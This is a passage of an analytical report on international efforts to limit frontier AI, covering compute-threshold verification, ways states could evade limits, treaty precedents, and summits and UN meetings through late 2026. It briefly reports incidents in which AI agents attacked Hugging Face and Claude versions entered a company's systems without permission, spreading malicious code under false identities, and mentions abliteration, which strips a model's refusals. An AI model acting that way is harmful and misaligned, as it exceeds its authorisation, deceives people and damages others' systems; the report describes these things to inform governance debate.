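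The most troubling part of the agreement is its ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to verify. Research is harder to control than chips because a better training method may be just a page of mathematics. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that harmless and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart. To enforce the ban, governments would have to watch scientists and restrict what they publish, and a government could easily abuse those powers. MIRI's researchers answer that without limits on research, the rest of the agreement would gradually stop working, as better methods made small clusters dangerous. Both points seem correct, so whether the ban is justified depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The researchers concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist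 yet.

### Why negotiators want to count chips

Most proposals for pacing or a ban rely on computing power because inspectors can't easily measure ability, and computing power leaves physical evidence. The operations in question are single additions or multiplications. Take a training run of 10^26 of them, on chips that can each do 10^15 a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Each then does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the run needs

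10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

One chip would take almost 8,000 years. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs about 29,000 chips.

A site that large would be hard to hide. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, it would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. It would need power lines built, and its waste heat would show up on satellite images. A handful of companies design and make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could start with their sales records.

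Lower limits are much harder to police. A run of 10^24 operations, MIRI's ceiling, takes about 290 such chips for 100 days. They would fit in one room and draw no more power than a large office building, so the draft also covers small clusters. Sixteen chips, which fall just within its exception, would take about five years to do 10^24 operations.

Inspectors would also need very accurate records. If a country owned five million chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 50,000 chips, more than enough for the training run of 10^26 operations.

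### How a country could get around a limit

Researchers keep finding better algorithms that achieve the same ability with less computing. If they cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,600 next year and 1,100 in three years. Faster chips reduce the number further. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but it would eventually cover computers at universities and ordinary businesses.

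A developer could distribute training across 30 sites of about 1,000 chips each, none of which would attract much attention. Exchanging updates over long distances slows training, but researchers have found ways to do it much less often. Splitting a project also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they had a 5% chance of discovering each site, independently of the others, they would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one. The chance of discovering a small site may be lower than 5%, however.

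**Ability gained after pretraining.** A limit on pretraining doesn't cover reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out. MIRI's researchers propose a separate, lower limit for it. But a model spends much of reinforcement learning attempting tasks, which from outside looks a lot like ordinary use by customers. An existing model can also do more with better tools, more time to think or more copies working together, none of which requires training.

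*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a limit on training computation as a stand-in for a better rule that is not yet workable, such as requiring international approval of a safety case for each system. The limit becomes less useful as methods improve, so it could perhaps gain a few years but can't permanently define which AI is dangerous.

### What inspectors could check now

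*Mechanisms* considers three tasks: finding out where the chips are, confirming that a known group of chips is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of a safety test are genuine. Many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but the paper concludes that physical access can often take their place. A country willing to admit inspectors to its data centres could therefore make an agreement verifiable much sooner than one that insists on remote monitoring.

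Few governments want a rival's inspectors near their most valuable computers, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see secrets. Researchers have a partial solution in which the owner records what its chips do and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the records, so that later changes can be detected. The inspectors choose pieces of the recorded work at random, and a machine reruns them and reveals only whether the results match. If a tenth of the recorded work were false, 50 random checks would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing all of it. This method works only for chips that the inspectors know about, and both countries have to trust the machine.

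*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. If each layer missed half of all violations, and the failures were independent, the six together would miss fewer than 2%. The failures wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that controls the building and the staff could interfere with several layers at once. Much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined attackers.

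Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds workable ways to verify some agreements but severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. No army will let a rival examine the software in its drones. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, work on the basic components of verification was under way by mid-2026, but the field needed many more teams.

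So a treaty signed today could rely on counting chips and inspecting large data centres. There is not yet a trusted way to confirm what the chips are computing without exposing secrets, and a few hundred hidden chips would be hard to find. For now, this favours a high limit over a low one, and it supports the request in *Pacing the Frontier* to develop the tools before anyone needs them.

### What earlier agreements can teach

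Altman told the Security Council that competing countries have come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Advocates mention four examples in particular, each a model for a different part of the problem.

Altman proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The agency's inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Comparing nuclear material with chips is reasonable, since both are scarce, countable and expensive to make. Countries that accept inspection also get help with peaceful uses, much as Altman's forum would offer its members AI. Ryan adds that nuclear safeguards were designed for rivals as well as friends.

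The analogy with nuclear inspections is weakest for the United States and China, the countries an AI agreement would most need to constrain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, but lets the United States, China and three others keep their weapons. Those five accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they offer. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests the agency's work in China as a useful precedent for AI. That work does show that Chinese institutions can work with foreign inspectors, but not that China would accept binding constraints. Theft of a trained model is also harder to detect than theft of nuclear material, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. An inspector who counts what is there will find nothing missing.

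Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better guide for two powers that distrust each other. They signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then argued for years about whether anyone could measure explosions accurately enough to enforce it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which amodo also cites, each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. An American and a Chinese team could start doing something similar with an AI training run without a treaty.

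Under a 1944 convention on civil aviation, countries agree on minimum standards for aircraft and pilots, certify their own, and generally accept one another's certificates. They also investigate accidents to prevent future ones, which is a good model for reporting AI incidents. Airlines from a country with poor standards may be unable to land elsewhere, so countries have a strong reason to comply.

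A plane has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but an AI model can be downloaded from abroad. Regulators also understand how planes work better than they understand how AI models work. Even so, American officials let Boeing do much of the safety assessment of its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. China was the first country to ground the plane. If countries accept one another's AI licences, they should keep the right to stop accepting them.

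The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed it before the science was complete, then tightened it as expert panels reported. They paid poorer countries to switch to alternatives and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. The treaty is probably the best example for anyone designing limits on AI that have to change with the evidence.

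Ozone depletion was also a much easier problem. Manufacturers could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, and refrigerants have no military value. A safer design such as Bengio's Scientist AI might serve as a substitute for more dangerous AI if it proved competitive, but nobody has shown that yet. Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also leaves evidence in the air, while a secret AI training run leaves nothing comparable. When a banned chemical reappeared in the 2010s, scientists used atmospheric measurements to trace much of it to eastern China.

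Twelve European countries founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory, in 1954 to build machines that none could easily afford alone. In his 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio suggested a related approach for AI: a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries that would share safety research and work on defences against rogue AI. A joint project might also reduce the number of competitors and make each less concerned about who wins. Both changes usually lower the risk in the Oxford model of a race.

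CERN, however, publishes its results and never had to persuade private companies to stop doing particle physics. A frontier AI laboratory modelled on it would have to keep its most dangerous work secret. It would also be just one more competitor unless governments closed the private AI companies, and closing them would give whoever governed the laboratory more power than any of those companies has now.

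## How governments have responded

By December 2026, governments had adopted some of the milder proposals, including shared scientific reports and plans for a channel to discuss AI incidents, but no international agreement limited how powerful an AI system could be. Governments' interest in catastrophic risk rose in 2023, faded in 2025 and returned in the summer of 2026.

### Four summits

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the heads of the leading labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He quoted that sentence in a speech shortly before the summit. This is unusually direct evidence that the statement influenced him, though ChatGPT had already made governments interested in AI, and Sunak wanted Britain to play a leading part. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States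 and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not legally binding, but the governments commissioned the scientific report that Bengio chairs, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting limits. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The promise was voluntary, so when Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026, no government could use the Seoul text to stop it.

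France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and called it an "action" summit rather than a safety summit. Investment, jobs and public-interest AI took up most of the agenda. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final declaration. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while British officials thought the text did too little about national security. Governments were losing interest in safety as the scientific account of the risks became more detailed. Bengio had published the first full edition of the safety report less than two weeks before the summit.

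India's summit in Delhi a year later focused on access to AI and its uses in development, but it included a session on safety, which Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records. Bengio said at the session that the change that worried him most was agents' growing autonomy, since they would work for days with passwords and internet access, and that what happened when they began to interact looked "a bit concerning". Less than five months later, OpenAI's agents found one another on an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face.

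### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers. The resolution confines both to non-military AI. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027.

The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, which its chairs summarise, and has no power to make rules. Its agenda includes safety, human rights, open-source software and help for countries that lack computing power, which leaves less time for catastrophic risk.

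Governments created these bodies partly out of fear of catastrophe and partly to include countries left out of earlier efforts. A UN advisory group had found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. The new bodies would give all of them a seat. The United States objected to the panel, even though the panel can only report on evidence. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against.

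### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Politicians have begun to use the language of the warnings without accepting the requests that came with them. Britain called the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another in September 2025, where its president quoted Hinton, according to the United Nations' record, *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the same meeting in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that superintelligence was "on the horizon", but his answer was "resilience", the remedy that critics of the warnings prefer.

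The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France called it while it held the Council's rotating presidency. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in the essay *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the attack on Hugging Face and a second group of incidents, in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities. Both companies had already promised to make their models more secure. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

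The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises France's argument that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which they could use for harm as well as for good.

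That argument has a good precedent. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This precedent fits loss of control less well, because a runaway program has no government or armed group behind it. But in 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, even though no government or armed group was behind the virus. The Council could probably take up either danger if its members agreed to.

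The United States disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He did promise to watch the technology closely.

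There is a reasonable case for the American position. A global regulator would give a say over American companies to governments that have no AI industry to lose, and to some that want AI for repression. A bad rule negotiated by 190 countries would also be very hard to repeal. But the position suits the United States because it leads in AI. Kratsios told allies that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits, which in practice would often mean using American systems.

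China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He called for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security, and said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" and against powers that seek "digital hegemony", without naming any. He also urged countries to promote open-source models. China had already proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025.

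Supporting an institution does not commit China to accepting limits on its own developers, though. A country that is behind gives up relatively little by calling for rules that would affect the leader first. Fu's enthusiasm for open models also conflicts with controls on misuse.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue must proceed by consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). Britain was much keener on common rules. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 it will seek a single set of global safety standards.

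The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not have to decide anything. If France had asked for a binding resolution, any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it, and one of them had just rejected global governance of AI in principle. For now, the Council can draw attention to frontier AI but is very unlikely to regulate it. In *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said that the UN was not driving the global discussion on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

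### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Council meeting. By the end of the visit, on 25 September, China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two countries were discussing a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security.

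Neither government accepted any limit on its developers. The agreement still matters because it is the only new arrangement of 2026 between the two countries that could slow frontier development on their own. It also shows that the United States, despite its refusal at the UN, is willing to coordinate with at least one other government.

An incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese electricity network, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that the American government ordered it. Washington tells Beijing it was an accident. It would certainly say so if that were true, but there might be an 80% chance that it would say the same after ordering the attack, so the message lowers Beijing's estimate only to 44%. If Washington also sends records of what the agents did, and would have had only a 10% chance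 of faking them convincingly, the estimate falls to about 7%.

A channel used only for assurances would therefore help little in a crisis. The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report one, and their companies first have to notice incidents. Those were obvious subjects for the November dialogue.

At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. This suggests they see AI incidents mainly as another way a conflict could start by mistake. That worry is much narrower than Bengio's, and a government can have it without believing that AI might permanently escape human control.

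### The Paris Call

France tried again on 9 November 2026, this time without needing American consent. President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is based on the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

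Accounts differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, leaving six countries, and adds Sakana AI, making ten companies. The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

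The signatories made three main commitments. First, they would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and loss of control, and publish the findings that aren't sensitive. Second, they accepted responsibility according to their role, so developers would disclose known risks and governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. Third, they would share warnings about serious incidents, and governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels.

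In the firmest new promise, the developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This would cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI could have shut those agents down in July if it had noticed them, and the developers only "recognize the importance" of monitoring.

Other passages are even weaker. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and only as far as it fits existing practice. They "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but don't promise to prevent it. Several of the companies publish open models, which makes a firm promise difficult. On incident reporting, the signatories agree only that it is worth exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would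 help. The Call contains no shared limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak.

### Declarations in place of action

The Paris Call was one of several such texts that autumn. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway had declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control. That week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly for a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he asked countries to develop it within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

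A year would be quick by UN standards. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and the first Dialogue met 22 months later, even though neither body has binding authority. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. The United States has already rejected the general idea.

In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded to the September speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation "requires practical solutions". He wants every country to license AI before development and again before release. He also wants companies to be liable for harm, and executives to be criminally liable if the harm is serious. He calls for a halt to the most dangerous work, especially work on AI that improves itself, and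 wants companies that can't meet basic safety requirements barred from national markets.

A country can adopt most of this list without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI wouldn't worry much about losing access to one small market, but it might worry about losing all nine countries that signed in Paris. Governments that call the danger urgent but promise only to explore a mechanism can be suspected of using a declaration as an easy way to look active.

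Declarations sometimes lead to concrete results. In 1985, governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that did not require anyone to cut any chemical, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which did. The Bletchley summit led to a series of scientific reports that governments still use. The Paris Call may lead to common tests, but it sets no dates and appoints nobody to check on progress, so it will be hard to tell whether the signatories have kept their commitments.

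### Access and present harms

Many governments outside the small group that hosts frontier developers are more concerned about missing out on AI's benefits and about its current harms than about catastrophe. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, complained to the General Assembly in September 2026 that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it.

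If AI could make up part of the shortage in a country with too few doctors, a two-year pause would clearly delay that help, in order to reduce a risk that experts can't agree on. Restrictions on the best models may also look like an attempt by rich countries to keep them for themselves. At the Delhi session, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and an adviser to the safety report, asked for more attention to harms that build up gradually, such as manipulation, anxiety about jobs and weaker social cohesion.

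Despite the argument over priorities, these concerns overlap with the researchers' warnings. Lula's complaint about a handful of companies is close to Bengio's concern about concentration of power. Some poorer countries also take the extreme risks seriously. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that today's hesitation must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, used a comparison with aviation in Delhi to explain why a country that doesn't build frontier AI should care whether it is safe. Singapore makes no aircraft, but it depends on its airport, so it has to care how other countries build and maintain planes. She also warned that badly targeted rules could lead citizens to believe wrongly that their government had protected them.

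The main conflict is over controls such as licences and delayed releases, which reduce misuse but can also keep useful models from the people with the fewest alternatives. An agreement that needs developing countries' votes will probably have to offer them access to AI in exchange for restraint, as the Montreal Protocol offered them money.

### What moved governments

The evidence that the warnings influenced governments is strongest for 2023. AI had caused no major incident, and Sunak quoted the researchers and executives when explaining why he was holding a summit. The evidence is weakest for 2025, when governments took little notice of the call for red lines and the statement on superintelligence that campaigners published that autumn, which asked for more than the 2023 letters had. By then the United States had a president who wanted fewer rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release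 of a cheap and capable model in January had left many governments more afraid of falling behind than of going too fast.

Public opinion doesn't explain this decline in government interest very well, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025.

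In 2026, Barrot gave the incidents as his reason for convening the Council, and France probably couldn't have called such a meeting in response to another open letter. But some experts treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary failure of computer security, and governments could have done the same. Two days before the Council met, the UN's scientific panel presented the attack as an example of how people might lose control of AI, and the Paris Call later listed loss of control among the risks to evaluate. The warnings seem to have affected how governments understood the incidents, even if they didn't cause the meetings.

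Another reason Miliband gave for acting was that the heads of the AI companies were "telling us in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to them. This warning also had influence, but it came from the people who run the companies, after their own systems had misbehaved.

The American position hardly changed. Kratsios had rejected centralised international control of AI in front of the same Council in September 2025, before any of the summer's incidents. Commercial and military rivalry is the most likely explanation, since a government that expects to win a race has little reason to let others set the rules. Rivalry can also lead a government to support international rules. Macron told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in the race to build frontier models, and a country trying to catch up benefits if those ahead slow down. France's support for such rules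 is therefore weak evidence that the warnings have persuaded it.

Binding rules on a country's own companies are better evidence that its government takes the warnings seriously, because they burden its own industry. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

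The European Union's rules have lasted longer, and the warnings contributed to them. Weeks after the pause letter of March 2023, members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the AI Act responded with their own open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but shared its concern about the speed of progress, and promised rules for very powerful AI. That November, when the French company Mistral was only months old, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, but the Parliament largely won. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code of practice that explains how to comply. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must examine, but lets them decide how much of that risk is acceptable.
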